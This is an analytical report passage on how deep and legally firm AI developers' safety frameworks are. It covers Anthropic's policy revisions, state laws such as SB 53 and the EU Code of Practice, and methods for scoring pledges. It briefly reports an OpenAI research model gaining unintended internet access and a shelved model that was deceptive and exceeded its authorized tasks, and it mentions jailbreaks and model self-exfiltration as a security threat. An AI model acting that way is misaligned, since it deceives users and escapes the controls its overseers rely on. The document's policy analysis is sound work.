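Version 3.0 replaced the if-then structure in February 2026. For models that could help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The promise has a depth of zero when measured against Anthropic's practice on the day it published the text, regardless of how good or bad the protections were.

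Its expected depth is probably above zero, though, because the protections could easily have weakened without it. The classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers. They also need continual work from people in many departments who have other priorities. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues discussed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update. This is anecdotal, but it is direct evidence that a published safeguard is harder to weaken.

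The promise is less clear about how much weakening it forbids. One sentence in the policy requires classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, while another commits it to keeping "equally or more robust measures over time". Suppose an expert needed 100 hours to get past the first classifiers and needs 400 hours to get past today's. The first sentence would let Anthropic return to 100 hours, but the second arguably requires it to stay at 400. An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgment calls on what the policy means.

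### Goals that are "not hard commitments"

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It may change them, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

The roadmap is low on obligation by the criteria of Abbott and colleagues, but its goals could still be deep. The evidence so far is mixed. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic was probably well on its way to meeting both goals already, since it took only five weeks. But it replaced the goal of launching the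 projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Another goal looks harder. In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would match or beat everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. It was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Since the company had been unsure it could do this, the goal did more than describe work already done. But Anthropic might have built the system without the roadmap, because it needs to find jailbreaks before attackers do.

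A high success rate would not show that the goals changed what developers do. Karnofsky explains that before adopting a goal, staff asked who would have to take part and whether those people thought it was doable. He compares this to a runner who runs faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. Downs and colleagues would expect goals chosen this way to have a high success rate whether or not they changed anything.

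Anthropic expects to carry out the policy's "plans as a company" whatever its competitors do. It might have done so without the policy too, in which case the plans have no depth.

The plans also differ in what they require. For AI systems that could sabotage important work, Anthropic promises to disclose the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk in its risk reports. For AI that greatly speeds up research, it also promises to take actions such as keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of misbehaviour by people or models.

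### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other developers do, but an appendix to its policy contains three conditional promises. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
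| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise can't require a delay much longer than Anthropic's lead. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company builds such a model before its safeguards are ready, and that finishing them would take another twelve months. If it would not otherwise pause, an unconditional promise to pause has an expected depth of 0.5 × 12, or 6 months. Suppose also that there is only a 20 percent chance that it would be clearly ahead at that point, with a lead of three months. The first promise then has an expected depth of 0.5 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.3 months, a twentieth as much. The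 real numbers are unknown, but the two conditions will always lower the expected depth.

The second promise has no depth relative to peers' practice, because it only requires Anthropic to do what its peers already do. It could be deep when measured against competitive pressure, because if Anthropic fell behind on safety, it would have to stop and catch up while its rivals kept going.

### The collective-action argument and its critics

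Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Easier definitions would have kept the pledge to pause in its original form but removed nearly all its depth, and an outsider comparing only the structure of the two versions of the policy might not have noticed.

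Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone prefers mutual restraint to a race. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, better enforcement among the careful companies would not help much, because the others would not want an agreement to hold back.

One objection is that the possibility of a pause gave staff a strong reason to keep the other promises, since the company might be unable to train its next model until a safeguard was finished. Karnofsky concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training, but replies that staff never dropped everything else to meet the old targets, and that people work harder towards goals they think they can reach. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have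 forced a very damaging pause.

Others worry that when one developer changes a promise, competitors may feel free to drop theirs. Karnofsky thinks a change made early and on principle does less damage than one made at the last moment, when the promise has become inconvenient.

Anthropic hopes to lead the field and pull other companies towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic also induces them to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that the practices it wants them to copy are still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic therefore helps create the competitive pressure that it gives as its reason for not pausing alone.

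Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise was very deep and Anthropic would have broken it, so dropping it made the policy much shallower but barely changed how long the company would actually pause. The critics can answer that the promise was already affecting conduct long before any pause, by making the safeguards urgent.

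### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Clauses about future thresholds are hard to judge because developers usually haven't reached the threshold yet. One such clause began to apply in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

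One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic had rewritten this test twice since February. It first asked whether a model could compress into one year what would take two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The later text compares the pace with the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI, which is a higher bar if that progress was faster than the 2018–2024 average. In July the company added that AI's contribution doesn't count if the overall pace stays the same. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without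 AI tools, and the tools bring it back up, AI has doubled the pace but the threshold is not met.

Outsiders disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought they probably had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed it before saying so. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most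 of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Meeting the threshold required little new work. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and finished its jailbreak-finding system in October. The clause may have been shallow, or the company may have acted early because it expected the threshold. The roadmap favours the second explanation for the jailbreak system, since Anthropic published that goal together with version 3.0 and finished the work a month before the filing.

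The most definite new duty requires Anthropic to have an external expert examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and the filing relied on expectations about future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The duty may therefore not have started yet. METR had reviewed the August report anyway, so for now the clause may mainly prevent Anthropic from ending outside reviews.

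Anthropic's announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company will assess itself more honestly if the result does not force it to stop. Under a promise to pause, declaring the threshold met could have halted Anthropic's main business. When a company judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, a harsher required response can make it less likely to admit that it has.

### Whether ASL-3 safeguards came from the policy

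The best evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct comes from Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks for the uses it worries about most. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required robustness. The policy also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer grounds to coordinate departments that might otherwise have put the work off.

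Karnofsky helped design such policies and has an interest in their success, but he doesn't claim they succeeded everywhere. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort. The policy led Anthropic to do more to protect model weights, including limiting how much data can leave its systems, though this may have taken effort away from ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote into the policy that the standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks the company probably meets that version even without the limits on outgoing data, which would mean the standard required less than the company ended up doing.

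The ASL-3 safeguards were a real departure from Anthropic's existing practice, but their cost was moderate. Anthropic says it could put them in place by itself and "at reasonable costs". Other developers later built similar classifiers, so fear of lawsuits or scandal might eventually have led Anthropic to do the same even without the policy. In that case, part of the policy's effect was to bring the safeguards forward.

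### Delays that no framework required

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

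Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't appear to have required the training delay. Its only promises to delay are the conditional ones, and Amodei's remark about how close the companies are suggests that Anthropic had no clear lead. The policy also says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, so the delay was consistent with it. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new laws, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a public show of restraint may have helped his case.

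A company that shows restraint unprompted makes its later promises look shallower, as does a country that cuts emissions early. A promise to delay training by six weeks might require nothing new of Anthropic but could be a deep commitment for a rival that would otherwise never wait.

Anthropic also announced an experimental rule: after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. If the company would otherwise have started at once, the rule's depth is a 14-day delay for each such model, even though the company can abandon the experiment at any time.

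Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. A list of past sacrifices therefore doesn't show what a company would do next time, or why.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

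OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access.

The incident is the obvious cause of the September pause. A company whose model has escaped its intended environment has strong reasons to stop and find the fault, whatever it has promised. Crediting a framework would require evidence that OpenAI would have restarted sooner or fixed less without it. The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards may be deeper than the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another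 before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which would be evidence of depth.

GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a case of an if-then commitment at work. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

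OpenAI had a standard, GPT-6.1 Astra failed it, and OpenAI did not release the model. But OpenAI had other reasons not to release it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and releasing it soon after a containment failure would have created legal and reputational risks. "Company standards" may also mean something other than the published Preparedness Framework. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, replaced the shelved model, the delay was about a month. An internal record showing that managers wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and that the standard stopped them would be much better evidence than the cancellation alone.

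### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For other developers, changes to the framework texts are more informative than any single act. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors' risks that could make its commitment shallower over time. When a rival releases a dangerous model with weak protections, Google DeepMind's own model adds less risk, so the framework may require fewer safeguards. This moves the commitment towards peers' practice, as Anthropic's clauses about competitors do. Meta's earlier pledge to stop development at its "critical" level of risk would have been deep if Meta would otherwise have continued and its models could realistically have reached that level.

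xAI came closest to a direct test when it dropped its draft thresholds the month after releasing a model that scored above them. The timing suggests that a threshold can disappear from a framework just when it would start to require something, although xAI may have had other reasons for the change.

### Why kept promises do not prove depth

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures about eight promises made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing would also score zero. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, so these low scores probably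 reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

A high score would be just as hard to interpret, because the companies might have promised only what they were already doing. Breaches can be a sign of depth, since a company is more likely to miss a requirement that goes beyond its existing practices, but carelessness can also cause them.

A company can also become more compliant by loosening its rules, without changing anything it does. In its review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a test named in the policy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and, in one domain, failed to design its tests to establish the required safety margin. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal. The new version of the policy then extended the testing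 interval from three months to six and dropped the specific margin. Under the new interval, the late round of tests would have been almost three months early.

A promise to publish also doesn't guarantee that the reports will be good. Anthropic has published the regular risk reports it promised, including its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. But METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good, and he relies on outsiders to compare them with other companies' reports.

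Cases where a promise clearly conflicted with a company's commercial interest would give better evidence of depth. A researcher could look for a release that was delayed because a required classifier wasn't ready, find out whether managers had proposed releasing the model without it, and check whether a competitor with no such promise released a similar model without such a classifier.

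## When law binds companies to frameworks they write themselves

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets them decide most of what the framework contains. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore be breaking the law. If a company had adopted its existing voluntary framework as its official one that day, the text's legal form would have become much firmer without any change in its depth.

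Suppose the law covers two developers, Rowan and Willow. Rowan's framework promises that its own staff will test each new model for at least one day. Willow's promises that outside experts will have twenty days to test each one. Rowan tests its next model for one day and complies with the law. Willow gives its experts only eighteen days, so it breaks the law and California can fine it up to $1 million, even though its model had far more testing than Rowan's.

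### What the three state laws require

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from using their own models internally.

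The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that clause does not require it to use any, so a framework that ruled them out might well comply. It must also describe how it approaches incorporating industry-consensus best practices, but that requirement does not make it match them.

The law itself fixes the content of other duties. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. These duties can be deep on disclosure even if the developer's framework promises little.

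The developer can also rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard the justification must meet. Willow could therefore cut its promise from twenty days to fifteen before its next release.

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists the same ten topics but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework duties identical, while METR (2026) thinks New York requires more detail. A one-line answer would be harder to defend in New York. That makes frameworks more precise but not deeper, since a developer can describe at length a test it has run for years.

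A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The act does not mention a power to set minimum safeguards.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording for the ten topics. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, including the requirement to follow the company's own framework. METR reads this as a check on procedure, because the act doesn't direct the auditor to assess whether the models are safe. Rowan would pass such an audit easily, but Willow's auditor might have to explain the two missing days.

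| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| What the developer chooses | Thresholds, safeguards, amount of testing, use of outside assessors | The same | The same, but it must hire a compliance auditor |
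| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most pro-regulatory ones made little progress. SB 53 itself became milder before it became law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

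SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill's requirements would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. For those companies, the duty to publish a framework was a shallow commitment because it required little change from their existing practice.

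### A framework that must be "state-of-the-art"

The European Union (EU) also has a standard for the framework's content. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

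The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework and keeping it up to that standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the definition of the term: "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice."

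Signatories still write their own frameworks. They decide how much risk to accept and which safeguards each level of risk requires, and must justify their criteria. But the Code fixes more of the content than the American laws do. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

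The Code also sets a minimum for security. According to METR's summary, signatories must aim to protect their models from non-state outside attackers and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its voluntary standards. If the Code's "insider threats" include sophisticated insiders, the Code required more than that standard did.

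California's Attorney General mainly compares a company's conduct with its framework. The EU's AI Office can also compare the framework with an outside standard, so Rowan's promise of one day's testing could get it into trouble in Europe even if it kept the promise. Signatories must give the Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

The depth that the "state-of-the-art" wording adds depends on what a company already does. Suppose three developers give outside experts 5, 15 and 25 days to test each model, and officials regard 15 days as best practice. Going beyond that might mean 18 days. The requirement would then have a depth of 13 days for the first developer, 3 for the second and zero for the third, which could cut its testing by a week and still comply.

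The reference point can then move. Once everyone tests for at least 18 days, officials may see that as best practice and expect more. The Code would then require further changes from companies without being amended. But if competition led all three companies to cut their testing to 5 days, and officials judged best practice by what companies do, the standard would fall too. The definition partly protects against this because it also refers to the forefront of research, so a better test invented at a university would count even if no company used it.

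Some evidence suggests that the wording requires real change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". METR built its example framework mainly from the Code's requirements but does not believe the result is state-of-the-art. If METR is right, a company could cover the Code's list of topics and still fall short of its opening promise. These judgments concern the text and do not show that any company changed its safeguards.

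The Code's introductory principles also make an exception, allowing a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, and its decisions will largely determine how much "state-of-the-art" requires.

### Why legal force might lower promises, or raise them

Governments often promise less in a treaty than they expect to achieve, in case they fall short. An AI company has the same reason to promise less in its framework, and the state laws don't require any other party to agree to the text. Suppose Willow can give outside experts twenty days for nine releases in ten, but only fifteen for the tenth. If it promises twenty, it will break the law about once in ten releases, at an expected cost of up to $100,000 per release, whereas if it promises fifteen, it will always comply. The experts get the same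 time either way. But if Willow would have given them ten days without any promise, promising fifteen instead of twenty cuts the depth of the commitment from ten days to five.

A company can also protect itself with vague wording. Stelling and colleagues find that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep the wording vague.

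The fines are probably too small to have much effect by themselves. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might matter more.

The opposite prediction is that public frameworks will improve because people can compare them. Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessments can push companies to do better, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If one company promises to use outside auditors, its competitors will find it harder to claim that this is impractical. Legal force could strengthen the effect because customers have more reason to believe a promise the state can enforce, so a careful company gains more by making a demanding one.

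The Illinois audits could help by showing which companies keep their promises. But readers who look only at the auditor's verdict may think better of Rowan than of Willow, and that would reward Rowan for promising less. Comparing companies can raise standards only if people compare what the frameworks require as well as how well companies follow them.

Public comparison of frameworks should work better in the United States than in Europe. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, though developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The Code requires only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. Officials will therefore have to apply most of the pressure in Europe.

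### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the voluntary policy would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

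A company with two documents can put what it is sure of achieving in the binding one and its more ambitious plans in the voluntary one, as the margin argument predicts. But a separate document may also just be a convenient way to answer a regulator's list of topics. A clause-by-clause comparison would support the margin argument if it showed that the compliance framework consistently promised less on the same subjects.

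SB 53 also places some limits on the voluntary policy. Its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could break the law by claiming in the policy to have a safeguard that it lacks.

Anthropic described much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, which suggests that the framework initially added little to them. It argued that the law's value is that it prevents companies from quietly abandoning such commitments when competition intensifies. That would give the law some expected depth as a rule against backsliding. But a company can still abandon a commitment openly if it publishes the change and a justification.

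### What the timing can show

Putting the laws and the revisions in order makes some explanations less likely.

| Date | Laws and the Code | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Companies begin publishing frameworks voluntarily |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 53 | |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic narrows its security standard on insiders |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes the Code | |
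| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for these developers begin | xAI publishes its final framework without its draft thresholds |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone and adds regular risk reports |

The first frameworks appeared more than a year before anyone introduced SB 53, so that law can't have caused them. The later changes are harder to explain. xAI removed its thresholds a month after the EU published the Code, which fits the prediction that legal force weakens promises. But xAI had also released a model that exceeded those thresholds a month before removing them, which alone could explain the change.

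Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and gave competition as its reason. Legal risk seems a less likely reason, because Anthropic had already designated a different document for legal compliance. The same revision added regular public risk reports, so it contains evidence for both predictions but doesn't settle either.

Companies could also respond to a law before it took effect. SB 53 was public for almost nine months before it became law, and METR had based an earlier version of its example framework on the Code's third draft. If a company loosened its framework in spring 2025 because it expected to be legally bound by it, a comparison of texts from before and after January 2026 would miss that effect. Climate analysts have the same problem with laws that governments pass shortly before making a pledge.

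A comparison group would help, but the three state laws set the same size thresholds. When New York's law takes effect, most of the developers it covers will already have been subject to California's for a year. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million would offer a better comparison, since SB 53's framework duty applies from the following calendar year. Researchers could compare changes in its framework with those at companies that were already covered or remained too small. Even then, a company growing that quickly would be changing in other ways that could affect its framework.

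Lawsuits could also provide evidence, especially if a court interpreted a hedged clause. A fine alone would not show whether the broken promise was demanding. If judges accepted "as appropriate" as an excuse for doing almost nothing, companies would learn that vague promises are safe. A strict reading would give them less to gain from vagueness, but more reason to promise only what they were already sure to do.

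## Whether a precise, firm pledge to weak safeguards should score as strong

Rowan, the hypothetical developer that promised to test each model for one day, has a very firm commitment under California's law, so it clearly deserves a high mark for legal form. But if Rowan would have tested every model for a day anyway, it is less clear that its pledge should count as strong.

The answer depends partly on what "weak safeguards" means. If Rowan had never tested a model before, a promise of one day of testing would still be lax, but it would have some depth. The argument below is about safeguards that a company would have had without its promise.

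### The argument against a high score

1. People use a score of strength to predict how much a pledge will change what a company does.
2. That change depends on the pledge's depth as well as its legal form.
3. Legal form is not a reliable guide to depth.
4. Therefore, a score based on form alone will mislead the people who use it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

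The first premise is true of some readers but not all.

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor | Has the company broken its word? | The exact text and its legal form |
| A hospital choosing a model | Will the model be safe enough? | Adequacy, and the chance that the company keeps its promise |
| A legislator deciding whether pledges make a law unnecessary | Does the pledge make the company act differently? | Depth, and the chance that the company keeps its promise |

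Stelling and colleagues expect regulators, investors, campaigners and companies that build on AI models to use their assessments. A regulator checking whether a framework covers everything the law requires has little need for an estimate of depth. The hospital also doesn't need to know whether a good safeguard exists because of a pledge. But a score for form would mislead the hospital too, since Rowan could score high even if a day of testing is not enough. The argument therefore works for the legislator as it stands, and it works for the hospital if the second measure is whether the safeguards are adequate, instead of depth.

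In the second premise, the half about depth is almost true by definition, because a company that keeps a promise to do what it would have done anyway has not changed its conduct. There are small exceptions. For example, an engineer who has to write down the company's testing policy may discover that her team has been skipping a test.

The evidence that form matters is mixed. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* reports that sanctions and expulsion were associated with more effective treaties, but complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not. Oversight may still help, because governments may add it to the treaties they find hardest to keep. An explicit promise also doesn't guarantee that an AI company will keep it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report on the model's tests and risks, although its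 framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. If form matters less than scorers assume, a score based only on form will be even worse at predicting conduct.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Downs found that deeper environmental agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, although his measure of depth was closer to a measure of effectiveness. Tørstad and Wiborg found that ambiguous climate pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. If AI frameworks follow the same pattern, precise frameworks will be deeper on average, so a framework's precision will be some evidence of its depth.

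But averages are a poor guide to a single pledge. Turkey's first Paris target was precise, yet it allowed nearly twice the country's emissions at the time. A company that writes its own framework also picks its own numbers, and it can most easily promise numbers it already meets.

The premises are true often enough to support a modest conclusion. Scorers can publish a score for form as long as they label it as form. If they label it as strength, many readers will take it as a prediction of how the party will behave, and for a pledge like Rowan's that prediction will be wrong.

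### Ways to combine form and depth

Suppose a scorer has rated three pledges from 0 to 1 on both form and depth. Pledge A is firm but shallow, like Rowan's. Pledge B is loosely worded but demanding, and pledge C is fairly firm and fairly deep.

| Method | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C is between A (first) and B |
| Depth alone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | C is between B (first) and A |
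| Equal average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | C, B, A |
| Average with three-quarters of the weight on form | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.675 | A, C, B |
| Form × depth | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.42 | C, B, A |

No pledge beats another on both measures, so the overall ranking depends on how the scorer combines them. In a weighted average, B comes first if form has less than a third of the weight, C if it has between a third and about 71 percent, and A if it has more than that.

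The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures into one, calls weights "essentially value judgements". Equal weights are also a judgement, and may hide the lack of a good reason for choosing them. The handbook recommends testing how much the results change under other reasonable weights. In this example, the scorer could report that C ranks first across a wide range of weights and that A ranks first only if form counts for much more than depth.

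An average also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a perfectly firm pledge with no depth would average 0.5, the same as a pledge that scores 0.5 on both. Rowan could raise its average as much by drafting its promise to score 0.1 higher on firmness as by making it 0.1 deeper.

Climate treaties show why scoring a precise, firm pledge to weak safeguards as strong can be a mistake. Dimitrov, Hovi and colleagues, in *Institutional and environmental effectiveness*, cite Scott Barrett's rule that a treaty succeeds only if it attracts participants, gets them to comply and requires substantial cuts. Suppose every country joined and obeyed a treaty that required no cuts. It would score 1 for participation, 1 for compliance and 0 for depth. Averaging those scores would give 0.67, but multiplying them would give zero, which matches the treaty's lack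 of effect on emissions.

### When to multiply

Multiplying is justified when the result is an estimate of how much conduct will change:

expected change = depth × chance that the company keeps the promise

Suppose a depth of 1 means 100 extra days of testing a year, and each pledge's form score equals the chance that the company keeps it. The expected increase is then 9 days a year for A, 24 for B and 42 for C.

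But a score for legal form doesn't give the probability that a pledge will be kept. Governments are not legally bound to achieve their Paris pledges, yet surveyed experts rated the European Union's as the most credible in the world, according to Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*. The quality of a country's institutions best explained how credible its pledges were. Similarly, the company behind pledge B might already have hired the testers and put a senior manager in charge. If that raised the chance of keeping the promise to 0.7, the expected change would be 56 days, more than for C. Scorers should therefore estimate the chance directly and treat legal form as one piece of evidence.

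The formula also assumes that a broken promise changes nothing. If each company instead delivered half the extra days whenever it broke its promise, the expected change would be 9.5 days for A, 52 for B and 51 for C. B would then rank first, although none of the scores had changed.

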